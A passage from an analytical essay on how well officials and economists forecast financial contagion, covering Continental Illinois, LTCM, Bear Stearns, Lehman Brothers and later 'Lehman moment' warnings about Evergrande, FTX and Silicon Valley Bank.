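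A real liquidation would probably have gone worse than that. The FDIC had years to collect on the bad loans, and a hurried sale would have raised less. Isaac also argued that a long bankruptcy would have frozen creditors' money, so a small bank that expected to recover most of its deposit might still have run out of cash. Hundreds of banks relied on Continental to clear their cheques. These are good reasons to expect that some of the small banks would have failed, but not to be certain, as Conover was, that all 66 would. Carlson and Rose cite a later paper by the economist Larry Wall, who argued that few of the exposed banks would have failed.

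The 179 most exposed banks were small, with combined assets of about $17 billion, less than half of Continental's. According to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the period, regulators also feared that several much larger banks might be next, including Bank of America, First Chicago and Manufacturers Hanover. A week after the guarantee, rumours of funding trouble at Manufacturers Hanover cut its share price by 11% in a day, and other big banks' shares fell too. It is unclear how much of this was contagion, because many large banks also had bad loans to developing countries, which would have worried investors in any case.

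Carlson and Rose summarise economists' studies of contagion in market prices. Studies of other large American banks and of foreign banks found little evidence that their share prices moved together more than usual during the crisis. But the interest rates that banks paid on large deposits rose relative to the rate on government debt, so Continental's troubles may have made borrowing more expensive for other banks. Shares in companies that borrowed from Continental fell as its troubles grew and rose on news of the rescue, which suggests that investors expected its failure to hurt its customers.

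The share-price studies are weaker evidence against the officials' prediction than they seem. The government stepped in within days of the first rumours, and investors who expected a rescue had little reason to sell other banks' shares. Steady prices could therefore mean either that investors didn't fear contagion or that they expected a rescue.

Kaufman (1988), in *Bank Runs*, gave a more general reason to doubt such predictions. People who withdraw money from one bank usually deposit it in another, or buy a security from someone who deposits the money. The banking system as a whole loses funds only if people hold cash instead, which Kaufman thought had probably led to nationwide contagion only twice in American history, in 1893 and between 1929 and 1933. Banks that gained deposits could lend to sound banks that had lost them. Large institutions like Continental's creditors would not have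 kept hundreds of millions of dollars in banknotes, so by this argument a failure would mostly have moved money between banks.

This works, however, only if lenders will lend to a sound bank that others have deserted, and what happened after the guarantee suggests that they may not. Carlson and Rose found that the run slowed after 17 May but did not stop, and another $7 billion left by 26 July, although creditors had an official promise that they would lose nothing. Some bankers told reporters that they feared delays in getting their money, or that lending to Continental was not worth the trouble of explaining it to their superiors. A bank that resembled Continental but had no guarantee might also have struggled to keep its lenders.

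Carlson and Rose also identified a danger that Conover's count did not include. Several of Continental's largest creditors were money market funds, which pool investors' cash, lend it for short periods and promise to repay a dollar for every dollar invested. Four of them had more than $100 million each in Continental, and at least one had about 7% of its assets there. A money fund has almost no capital to absorb losses, though it can usually round its share price up to a dollar as long as its assets are worth at least 99.5 cents per share. A fund with 7% of its assets in Continental would therefore have broken its promise if it lost little more than 7% of that holding. Investors might then have pulled out of other money funds, which lent to many large banks.

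The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the forecast that unpaid debts would certainly have caused a chain of 66 failures, because that forecast depends on loss rates that can be estimated. The evidence is much weaker on whether large lenders would have abandoned other big banks. The Congressional Budget Office said at the time that the long-term effect of a general loss of confidence was "impossible to measure" but could have been "enormous". Three decades later, with far better data, Carlson and Rose also wrote that nobody can know what would have happened if the money funds had taken large losses.

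### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy individuals. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar securities would move closer together. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had more than $100 billion of assets and a little under $5 billion of capital. It also had derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of more than $1 trillion.

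In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened. By late September the fund had lost roughly 90% of its capital. On 23 September, after meetings at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve arranged the talks but did not lend any money.

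William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, explained the decision to the House banking committee on 1 October. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from seizing a firm's assets, but American law lets the other parties to most derivatives contracts end them and sell the collateral immediately. McDonough expected LTCM's counterparties all to do this at the same time. He said the sales would have hurt investors who had never dealt with LTCM, and that uncertainty about how far prices would fall might have stopped some markets from working for a day or longer. Investors would then have fled other private debt, forcing more sales.

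Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, gave much the same account at the same hearing, but said that LTCM's troubles would hardly have caused a ripple eighteen months earlier. In his view, the danger came from a large sale in markets where investors were already frightened and buyers were scarce. A forecaster therefore could not have told from information about LTCM alone whether its failure would be harmless or cause a crisis.

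Direct losses alone would not have justified the forecast. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of the main American financial regulators, reported in 1999 that LTCM's seventeen largest trading partners might have lost between $3 billion and $5 billion in total, or at most about $300 million each on average. Most of the fourteen rescuers contributed $300 million each. Large banks could survive losses of that size, so the case for a rescue depended on the fire sale.

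Kevin Dowd, an economist, argued in a 1999 paper for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, that the Federal Reserve's fears were exaggerated and that LTCM would not have collapsed without its involvement. On the morning of the rescue, the investor Warren Buffett, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG had offered to buy the fund and put in nearly $4 billion of new capital, but the deal fell through. Dowd argued that the Federal Reserve's involvement helped the fund's managers and owners get better terms than Buffett had offered.

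Buffett's offer shows that a private buyer with enough cash existed, which undermines any claim that officials had to choose between their own rescue and a disorderly bankruptcy. But the offer is weak evidence of how harmful that bankruptcy would have been. Dowd has much better evidence on the forecast that LTCM would have gone bankrupt if the Federal Reserve had done nothing than on the forecast that its bankruptcy would have seized up the markets.

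Later events don't settle the second forecast either. The rescuers wound up the fund over the next year or so and got their money back, which suggests that its assets were worth considerably more to patient owners than they would have fetched in a quick sale. That fits McDonough's account of a fire sale, but it also fits Dowd's view that a private buyer had good reason to step in, and it doesn't show that a fire sale would have brought down other firms. Markets remained turbulent for weeks after the rescue, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times between late September and mid-November. Part of the distress that officials feared was already under way because of Russia, and LTCM's survival did not prevent it.

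### Bear Stearns, 2008

Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American investment bank, had invested heavily in mortgages. It financed much of its business with repos, which are very short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities. On Monday 10 March 2008 it had about $18 billion in cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. By Thursday evening it had about $2 billion, because lenders had refused to renew their loans and clients had moved their money elsewhere. Its executives told officials that it would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning.

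The Federal Reserve lent Bear Stearns enough to open on Friday. On Sunday, JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm, and the Federal Reserve announced a new programme to lend directly to other large securities firms. Under the final terms of the sale, the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion against mortgage securities and other assets that JPMorgan did not want to keep.

Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan, told the Senate banking committee on 3 April that a sudden bankruptcy would probably have led to a chaotic unwinding of Bear Stearns's positions. It could have cast doubt on thousands of firms that traded with Bear Stearns and on others in similar businesses. The damage could have been severe and very hard to contain, and he expected it to reach households and companies as asset prices fell and credit became scarcer. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, gave the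 committee a similar warning, which included further falls in house prices. Neither gave a numerical probability for these outcomes.

Officials based their prediction mainly on Bear Stearns's connections. Bernanke later wrote in his memoirs that it had about 5,000 trading partners and 750,000 open derivatives contracts. If the firm had failed, its repo lenders would have been left with securities that few people wanted to buy, and many of them would have sold immediately. Other investment banks owned similar securities and borrowed in the same way, so they would have faced falling asset prices and nervous lenders at the same time. The number of contracts is a poor guide to the danger because it does not show how much money anyone stood to lose. The speed of the run on Bear Stearns is stronger evidence, because its rivals could have lost their funding just as quickly.

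As in March 2023, officials announced a rescue and a new lending programme on the same weekend, so any calm that followed cannot show whether the forecast was right. The Federal Reserve eventually recovered its loan in full, with interest, but this does not show that the failure would have been harmless. The Federal Reserve could wait several years for repayment, while a repo lender that had to sell its collateral on Monday morning could not.

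Bear Stearns, however, has a close comparison in Lehman Brothers, which was larger and also depended on short-term loans. Lehman went bankrupt six months later without a rescue, and a panic followed. That makes the officials' forecast for March more believable. But the financial system was weaker by September, and the two failures would not have affected the same markets. Greenspan's point about LTCM applies here too.

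Some critics also think the comparison is flawed because the first rescue made the second failure worse. Peter Wallison, a former Treasury official who served on the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, called the rescue of Bear Stearns a serious mistake in his dissent from the commission's 2011 report. Bear's shareholders had lost most of their money, but its lenders had lost nothing. On this view, lenders to other investment banks concluded that the government would protect them too, so they were slower to leave or demand safer terms. Lehman's managers also had less reason to sell the firm cheaply while they still could. In the critics' view, the surprise when no rescue came did more damage than the loss.

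The House Banking Committee's staff wrote in their report on Continental that government help for several large banks had already persuaded investors that lending to the biggest ones was safe. The FDIC had been trying to undo that belief by making large depositors at some failed banks accept losses, but it stopped when it guaranteed Continental's debts. The staff expected the guarantee to restore the old belief.

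Continental is also a reason not to overestimate how much lenders learn from a rescue. Its lenders kept leaving even with a written promise from the FDIC, whereas Lehman's had only the example of another firm. In the months after March 2008, investors still charged far more to insure Lehman's debt than they had before the crisis, so they didn't treat a rescue as certain, though they may have thought it likely. The price of that insurance depended on both the chance that Lehman would fail and the chance that the government would then pay its lenders. Neither chance can be worked out from the price alone, so the price can't show how much of the later panic came from the rescue of Bear Stearns.

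## What did experts expect when Lehman Brothers failed?

Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, six months after the rescue of Bear Stearns, and a panic followed within days. Because nobody rescued Lehman, forecasts about its failure can be compared with what happened next. The comparison is complicated because officials later gave a different account of what they had expected, and economists disagree about how much of the panic Lehman caused.

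Lehman was the fourth-largest American investment bank, with $639 billion of assets, and had lost heavily on real estate. Early in 2008 it was borrowing more than $200 billion through repos, the same kind of short-term secured loans that Bear Stearns's lenders refused to renew that March.

### Before the last weekend

Few stock analysts expected Lehman to fail. *La insolvencia de Lehman Brothers en septiembre de 2008*, by Fernández and Aguirreamalloa, examines 106 analyst reports on the firm published between January and September 2008. According to *Lehman Brothers collapse* (2012), a summary by Fernández's business school, IESE, 65% of the reports recommended buying the shares and only one recommended selling. The firm that recommended selling thought the shares were overpriced by about $5 and did not predict a collapse. Analysts were little more pessimistic in September. Of 14 reports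 that month, seven recommended buying, five recommended keeping and two recommended either, according to The Corner's *An impending euro catastrophe?* Morgan Stanley recommended buying on 10 September.

In 2008, 8% of analysts' recommendations across all companies were "sell", according to International Business Times' *Lehman bust highlights analyst group-think disease* (2009). At that rate, 106 reports on Lehman would have included eight or nine "sell" recommendations, so analysts seem to have rated Lehman more favorably than the average firm. But their recommendations were forecasts of Lehman's share price, so they don't show what analysts thought its failure would do to others.

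Investors in credit markets were more worried, though accounts differ on how much. The IESE summary describes the price of insuring Lehman's debt as not particularly high and similar to that of fellow investment banks Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs. The Federal Reserve staff's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), dated 11 September, reported that the cost of insuring investment banks' debt had risen noticeably since early August and that Lehman's share price had dropped sharply. A price similar to Merrill's was not much evidence of safety, since Merrill had to sell itself to Bank of America the weekend Lehman failed.

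After the Bear Stearns rescue in the spring, Federal Reserve staff in New York and Washington analysed how Lehman might run out of cash and how the Federal Reserve might help. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016), which reconstructs this planning from official records, shows that staff continued the work until 13 September and reported much of it to senior officials. One option was to replace Lehman's lost repos with loans from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), the programme for securities firms that the Federal Reserve had announced on the weekend of the rescue.

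Officials had therefore considered that Lehman might fail, but their economists' forecasts gave little weight to a financial collapse. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008), a confidential staff briefing dated Friday 12 September, predicted a sharp slowdown in the third quarter and a modest rebound in the fourth. The staff expected the Federal Reserve to hold its interest rate at 2% until early 2009 and raise it to 3% by the end of that year. They raised the odds they gave to both a credit crunch and an overheating economy.

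### The weekend of 13 and 14 September

Lehman's lenders and trading partners deserted it during the week of 8 September, and by Friday it had almost no cash. On Thursday, days after the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told Bernanke and Geithner that people were calling him "Mr. Bailout" and that he could not do it again.

On Friday morning Bernanke and Paulson had breakfast together. In his memoirs, Paulson quotes Bernanke as saying that if Lehman failed, they could "only hope" the market would have had plenty of time to prepare. The journalist David Wessel reports that on a conference call afterwards, the two men reassured each other and their colleagues that Lehman's trading partners had had time to protect themselves and that the Federal Reserve had new ways to lend to other investment banks.

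The plan for the weekend was to sell Lehman privately. The British bank Barclays nearly agreed to buy it, and a group of Wall Street firms agreed to lend $40 billion against Lehman's worst assets to make the deal possible. The deal fell through on Sunday morning because British regulators insisted on a vote by Barclays' shareholders, which would have taken a month or two to organise. Bernanke recalls asking Geithner whether the Federal Reserve could keep Lehman afloat by lending against the broadest possible collateral. Geithner replied that this would only be "lending into an unstoppable run".

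That afternoon, officials told Lehman's executives to file for bankruptcy. Harvey Miller, a bankruptcy lawyer at the meeting, warned that the effects would be dire. Alan Beller, a lawyer representing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulated Lehman, answered that officials were "fairly confident" their announcements would calm the markets the next day. The announcements included looser terms for PDCF loans and continued lending to Lehman's New York brokerage, which stayed open for three more days. Miller's forecast proved much more accurate, though Lehman's side had a strong incentive to make bankruptcy sound dangerous.

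### The day after

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate, met on 16 September 2008. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008), the staff had barely changed their growth forecast for the second half of the year since August and had slightly lowered their forecast for 2009. They still expected slow growth in the fourth quarter. Several committee members and regional presidents had become more pessimistic about the near term, and participants were highly uncertain about financial developments, but most still expected a gradual recovery in 2009.

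The staff forecast is weaker evidence than it seems of what the Federal Reserve expected from Lehman's bankruptcy. The surviving briefing papers for the meeting are dated 11 and 12 September, so the staff probably did most of their work before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. What the participants said at the meeting is better evidence, because they spoke more than a day after the filing.

Three regional Fed presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail. Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor who had spent the weekend at the New York Fed, said that repo trading was holding up. He thought the wider threat came from American International Group (AIG), an insurer that was running out of cash. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, thought it was too soon to judge the decision. He also warned, according to the transcript reproduced by ForexLive, that the failures and near-failures of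 the past two weeks would probably have a significant impact. He wanted to cut rates but had no vote that day.

The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) includes draft options to cut the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, hold it or raise it by a quarter. The committee voted unanimously to hold. Bernanke said policy was "looking actually pretty good", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis*. He also warned that the country was not yet free of "significant systemic risk", and persuaded the committee to let the Federal Reserve supply foreign central banks with as many dollars as they needed.

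A week later, on 23 September, Bernanke (2008) explained the decision to the Senate banking committee. He said Lehman's troubles had been public for some time, and the high cost of insuring its debt showed that investors knew it might fail. "Thus, we judged that investors and counterparties had had time to take precautionary measures." Markets were in turmoil by then, which he blamed on Lehman's default, "perhaps manageable in itself", combined with the unexpectedly rapid collapse of AIG.

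### What happened instead

The table compares the mid-September forecasts with the results. The output figures are current official estimates.

| | Forecast, 12 to 16 September 2008 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output, fourth quarter of 2008 | Slow growth (Federal Reserve staff) or a modest rebound (New York Fed staff) | Fell at an annual rate of more than 8% |
| 2009 | Gradual recovery (most participants) | Output fell until the middle of the year, and unemployment reached 10% |
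| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 2% until early 2009, then up to 3% by the end of the year (New York Fed staff) | Near zero from December 2008 and throughout 2009 |
| AIG | No public money (Paulson and Geithner, 15 September) | $85 billion loan the next day |

The forecast of a recovery in 2009 was too vague to rule out much. A generous judge could mark it correct because output began to grow again in the second half of that year, but that growth started from a far lower level than anyone at the meeting had described.

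Forecasters were still too optimistic after the panic had become obvious. By 24 October the New York Fed's staff were recommending a cut in the federal funds rate to 1%, citing a "rapid deterioration" in the economy. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* for its late October meeting, most officials expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1.2% to 1.8% over the second half of 2008. On current estimates it shrank at about 5%. Forecasters were therefore wrong in September partly because they misjudged Lehman and partly because they misjudged how weak the economy already was and how badly scarce credit would hurt it.

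The run on money market funds was the most specific surprise. The Reserve Primary Fund held about $785 million of Lehman's debt, little more than 1% of its assets. Money funds had as little room for losses as in 1984, so losing that 1% was enough to break the fund's promise to repay a dollar a share. On 16 September the fund stopped investors from withdrawing their money. Investors then pulled out of other funds that lent to companies and banks, and bought government debt instead. Crane Data, which publishes data on money funds, notes that Federal Reserve officials had thought AIG was a bigger danger to the funds than Lehman.

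Other damage was visible sooner. On Monday evening Paulson heard that General Electric, an industrial company, was struggling to sell its short-term debt. On Tuesday he learned that the administrator of Lehman's London business had frozen customer assets, which he called "completely unexpected". Investors also began to treat the debt of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as much riskier than they had on Sunday.

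Officials then changed their minds about AIG. The company had asked the Federal Reserve for help on 9 September, and on the night of 14 September Geithner still found a rescue "inconceivable". Early on Tuesday 16 September he received a staff analysis suggesting that AIG's failure would do more damage than Lehman's, partly because of its derivatives and its many ordinary customers. By morning he thought that letting AIG fail "seemed like a formula for a second Great Depression". The Federal Reserve agreed to lend the company up to $85 billion, at an interest rate above 11%, and the government took rights to 79.9% of its shares.

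Bernanke later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that there had been an 80% chance of a second depression if AIG had failed. That forecast can't be tested because the government rescued AIG. Forecasts about Lehman are also hard to test, because within weeks of its failure officials had rescued AIG, supported the money funds and put public money into the largest banks. The damage that followed Lehman's failure is therefore only what remained after very large rescues of other firms.

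### What did officials really believe?

In 2009 Bernanke told the FCIC that officials had been "very sure that the collapse of Lehman would be catastrophic". He repeated this in 2010 and in his memoirs, and Paulson and Geithner have written much the same. Bernanke said he regretted his testimony of 23 September 2008 because it had fed the mistaken impression that the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman. In this account, officials forecast the disaster correctly but lacked the legal power to prevent it, because Lehman did not have enough good collateral for the loan it needed.

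Ball disputes both parts. He thinks Paulson made the decision mainly because he feared a political backlash, and that Paulson and Federal Reserve officials thought, or at least hoped, the damage would be limited. Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's top lawyer, gave some support to this view in 2010, when he told the FCIC's staff that officials thought the market was preparing itself and that the effects were "greater than I think we expected".

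The meeting of 16 September is some of Ball's best evidence. Bernanke may have been trying to reassure the public when he spoke to the Senate, but he had much less reason to do so in a private meeting whose transcript would stay secret for five years. Someone certain of catastrophe would be unlikely to call a 2% interest rate "pretty good" the day after it began. The quotation from Friday's breakfast is also good evidence, because it weakens Paulson's own claim that officials foresaw a "nightmare".

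Officials' change of mind about AIG also suggests that they had not expected a catastrophe. If they had, they would have learned little from Monday's events, yet those events seem to have been one reason they rescued AIG. This evidence is less clear because the staff's new analysis of AIG was another reason.

Officials did prepare for serious trouble. They loosened the terms of their emergency loans on Sunday, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve's policy committee authorised supplying more dollars to foreign central banks as needed. Bernanke has written that on Sunday Geithner compared the preparations to putting "foam on the runway", a precaution for a crash landing. Nobody wrote down a probability, but the most plausible reading is that officials thought a panic was possible, perhaps likely, and hoped it would not come.

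That omission makes a large difference to their score. If officials gave a panic a 30% chance, their Brier score for the forecast is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50%. If they gave it 95%, as Bernanke's later account implies, the score is 0.0025, almost perfect.

Several economists doubt Ball's case, though mostly on other grounds. Ball estimates that Lehman needed to borrow about $88 billion to keep operating for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets eligible as collateral for PDCF loans. He puts its capital at between −$2 billion and +$13 billion, close to the line between solvent and insolvent. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, call this capital estimate very optimistic, since Lehman had shown its accounts to potential buyers worldwide and found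 no buyer except Barclays. They cite William Cline and Joseph Gagnon's estimate that Lehman was short by $100 billion to $200 billion. They also argue that lending to a firm widely thought bankrupt would have cast suspicion on every other firm that borrowed from the Federal Reserve.

*Larry Ball's The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2022), a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, accepts that the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman. But the reviewer thinks the decision not to was reasonable, because firms that expect rescues take more risks. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, doubts that a rescue would have done much to resolve the crisis. He thinks officials could reasonably have believed beforehand that a rescue would bring few economic benefits and serious political damage.

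These objections concern whether officials should have rescued Lehman, and do little to challenge Ball's claim that officials underestimated the damage. Kling's defence is even consistent with that claim, since anyone certain that bankruptcy would be catastrophic would have seen large benefits in avoiding it. In *Learning the Right Lessons From the Financial Crisis*, a newspaper column about Ball's book, Mankiw (2018) calls Bernanke's expectation that markets would take the bankruptcy "in stride" a mistaken judgement. Mankiw is a friend of Ball's, but the records support him on this point.

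### Did Lehman cause the panic?

A forecast that the damage from Lehman's failure would be contained was wrong only if the failure caused the panic that followed. Three groups of economists give reasons to doubt that it did.

The economists John Taylor, John Cochrane and Luigi Zingales think the government frightened investors with an alarming but poorly explained plan. On 23 and 24 September, Paulson and Bernanke asked Congress to approve the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), under which the government would buy bad assets from banks. The Treasury had set out the plan in a draft of two and a half pages. The economists point to the extra interest that banks charged one another for short-term loans and the price of insuring financial firms' debt. Both measures of stress moved little after Lehman's bankruptcy and jumped after the TARP testimony.

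Dumontaux and Pop (2013), in *Contagion Effects in the Aftermath of Lehman's Collapse*, tested this claim with an event study, which measures how far prices move around an announcement beyond what would normally be expected. The share prices of American financial firms, and the cost of insuring those firms' debt, reacted significantly more to Lehman's bankruptcy than to the TARP testimony. The method cannot fully separate the bankruptcy from other bad news at the time, such as the troubles at AIG. But General Electric's difficulties, the freeze at the Reserve Primary Fund and the rush into government debt all came before the testimony, which also counts against Taylor's view.

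If Taylor is right, officials were correct that the markets could absorb Lehman's failure, and their mistake was what they did next. A forecast of no general panic by the end of October would still have been wrong. Taylor's argument is also a weak excuse for the officials, because they were predicting the consequences of their own decision, and those included the government's alarmed response.

Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman, two historians of banking panics, think the panic began in the first half of 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed. The Capital Spectator's *Lehman's Lessons* quotes their argument that a large firm's failure is typically an effect of a panic, not its cause. The failure gets the blame because it is visible, while much of the earlier run happens out of public view, in short-term debt markets.

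On this view, the panic had already started when Lehman failed, so officials' error was underestimating how weak the financial system was, rather than failing to predict a panic. This makes the forecast of containment look worse, because Gorton and Tallman also argue that letting a large bank fail during a panic causes runs on other banks. Lehman's failure could therefore have spread the panic even if it didn't start it.

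Housing losses are another possible explanation. Helwege, who stresses that a shared loss can look like contagion, would expect firms that had bought similar mortgage assets to get into trouble at about the same time, whichever failed first. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) similarly calls Lehman's failure the spark and the financial system's shortage of capital the dry tinder. By the end of August 2008, shares in large American banks had already lost more than 40% of their value. SRISK, an estimate of how much capital firms would lack in a severe downturn, based on their share prices and debts, had peaked in July at more than $900 billion, which exceeded the combined capital of the 25 largest American banks.

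The pattern of damage partly fits this explanation. Dumontaux and Pop found that Lehman's bankruptcy did the most harm to the largest firms, firms in businesses similar to Lehman's, and mortgage companies, and that firms with weaker finances suffered more. Investors therefore seem to have distinguished weak firms from strong ones rather than selling indiscriminately. AIG had asked for help six days before Lehman's bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy can't have caused all of AIG's trouble.

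Metrick (2019) points out in the case study *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy H* that distress also reached many firms with no direct links to Lehman. Shared housing losses could explain this, but so could contagion through fire sales or through doubts about similar firms. It shows only that unpaid debts were not the main way distress spread.

A common shock would excuse the forecast if it would have left the other firms in just as much trouble without Lehman's bankruptcy. Many would have been in some trouble anyway. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think that saving Lehman would probably only have postponed the worst of the crisis, and that AIG, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and others would soon have needed help. But the Reserve Primary Fund's share price fell below $1 because the fund held Lehman's debt, and customers of Lehman's London business lost access to their assets because of the bankruptcy.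 Both harms count as contagion even under the narrow definition.

Anyone who expected containment, as Beller did on Sunday afternoon, therefore failed to foresee the panic. Bernanke's forecast is harder to classify, because he expressed hope beforehand and claimed certainty afterwards. How much of the recession to attribute to Lehman's failure remains uncertain, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Lehman had survived. The shared losses also make the mistake harder to excuse. The shortage of capital was visible in share prices by July, which was reason to expect the system to cope badly with the next large failure.

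## How have warnings of another Lehman turned out since 2008?

Since 2008, "Lehman moment" has been the usual name for one firm's failure that sets off a general panic. Commentators have used the phrase about Chinese property, cryptocurrency, banks and company loans, but no worldwide panic followed any of these cases. The warnings were not all false alarms, though, because similar firms often failed soon afterwards, and officials stepped in within days in the two banking cases.

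### Evergrande, 2021

Evergrande was China's second-largest property developer and owed about $300 billion. In August 2020 the Chinese government cut off loans to the most indebted developers under its "three red lines" policy. By September 2021 Evergrande was struggling to pay interest on its bonds, and share prices fell around the world. The Week's *Evergrande* called it the heaviest sell-off in months and reported that some analysts feared China's "Lehman Brothers moment".

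Most economists who published forecasts disagreed with warnings that Evergrande would become another Lehman. Strategists at Citigroup, Barclays and UBS thought that outcome unlikely, as Vishnoi (2021) reported in *Evergrande may not become China’s ‘Lehman Brothers’, argue Citi and Barclays strategists*. Leland Miller, head of the research firm China Beige Book, said in The Globe and Mail's *Why China’s Evergrande is causing anxiety in global markets* that there was "no real risk of wider contagion" because Beijing can order its banks to lend to whomever it chooses. Laurence Boone, chief economist of the OECD, expected the financial effect abroad to be "fairly limited" because Chinese and Western markets were only weakly linked, according to Terra Daily's *Crunch time for Evergrande but no Lehman moment*.

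The warnings about Evergrande were vaguer. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho wrote that the company could turn out to be China's "house of cards" (quoted in Langer, 2021, *Evergrande kollaps er Kinas Lehman-moment, men ikke starten på en global finanskrise*). Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, agreed that it was not a Lehman-type situation but called it "far worse" in other ways, because it was a symptom of an economy built on debt (quoted in Barrett and Gordon, 2021, *Evergrande is more a symptom of China’s flawed economy*).

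Evergrande defaulted in December 2021, and a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024. Other Chinese developers also defaulted, including Fantasia and Kaisa in 2021, Sunac in 2022 and Country Garden, previously the country's largest by sales, in 2023. By then, developers responsible for about 40% of Chinese home sales had defaulted. Yet the S&P 500 reached a record high on 21 October 2021, a month after the sell-off over Evergrande.

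Much of the damage to other developers came from a common shock. The borrowing limits applied to all of them, and home sales in August 2021, before Evergrande missed a payment on its dollar bonds, were already 18.7% lower than a year earlier. But Chinese buyers usually pay for flats before they are built, so Evergrande's unfinished towers gave them a reason to avoid other private developers. In the summer of 2022, buyers at hundreds of stalled projects stopped paying their mortgages. The buyers' loss of trust looks like contagion from Evergrande to similar firms, though nobody can say how many of the later defaults it explains.

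Warnings that Evergrande's failure would cause global panic were false alarms, but warnings of panic inside China are harder to judge because the state intervened. On 22 September 2021 the central bank put $18.6 billion into credit markets, and from 2022 the government financed the completion of unfinished homes. Many of the reassuring forecasts had assumed that it would act. Oxford Economics' *Evergrande matters, but it’s not a ‘Lehman moment’* (2021) noted that markets expected the authorities to contain the damage, "probably correctly". These forecasters were right about the outcome, but they had predicted the combined effect of Evergrande's failure and the government's response. Chanos's diagnosis has held up, since the property slump went on for years, but he gave no date.

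### FTX, 2022

FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers traded digital coins and left them on deposit. It had secretly passed customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. In early November 2022 a news report raised doubts about Alameda's finances, and Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, said he would sell his firm's holding of a coin that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. Binance agreed to buy FTX but pulled out a day later, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, about $8 billion short of what it owed customers. No government rescued FTX, which makes it easier to check forecasts of how its failure would spread.

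On the day in November 2022 that the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, Changpeng Zhao, head of its rival Binance, said that 2008 was probably an accurate comparison and predicted cascading effects. Analysts at JPMorgan had just warned of a cascade of forced sales that could push bitcoin down to $13,000. On 21 November Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that crypto was not yet large or connected enough to threaten the financial system. On 30 November Janet Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, called FTX's collapse a Lehman moment "within crypto" and noted that it had not spread to the banks.

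Inside crypto, the warnings came true. BlockFi, which took deposits of coins and lent them out, had about $355 million stuck on FTX and had lent Alameda roughly $670 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 28 November. The lending arm of Genesis, another large crypto lender, stopped withdrawals on 16 November and went bankrupt in January 2023. Bitcoin fell, as JPMorgan's analysts had predicted, but only to about $15,500, which was above their figure.

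BlockFi's failure counts as contagion even under a narrow definition, because its losses came from direct exposure to FTX. But a common shock had already weakened it. Crypto prices had been falling for a year, and several lenders had collapsed in the summer of 2022. That July, FTX had given BlockFi a credit line of up to $400 million, without which BlockFi might have failed sooner.

Cunliffe's forecast held because banks and ordinary investment funds had lent little to crypto firms. The main exception was Silvergate, a small Californian bank that held deposits for crypto firms. Those deposits fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in the last three months of 2022, and the bank sold bonds at a loss to repay them. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it would close. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, also in California, received worrying news the same day.

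### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its technology clients' money into long-term, government-backed bonds. The bonds were almost certain to be repaid, but their market price fell when interest rates rose in 2022. Banks may leave such losses out of their capital if they intend to hold the bonds until repayment, but they must count the losses on any bonds they sell.

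The weakness was public, but few people expected a run. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of SVB, about three times as many as at similar banks, but the Federal Reserve's review in April 2023 concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerability. Moody's, a credit rating agency, still rated SVB's parent company a solid A3 on the morning of 8 March. Two days earlier Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, had put American banks' unrealised losses on bonds at about $620 billion, and added that banks were "generally in a strong financial condition". Byrne Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, had pointed out in February that SVB was close to insolvent if its bonds were counted at market prices.

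On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators then closed the bank. Continental Illinois had taken more than a week to lose a similar share of its deposits in a run. SVB's depositors knew one another, could move money by phone, and mostly had far more in the bank than insurance covered.

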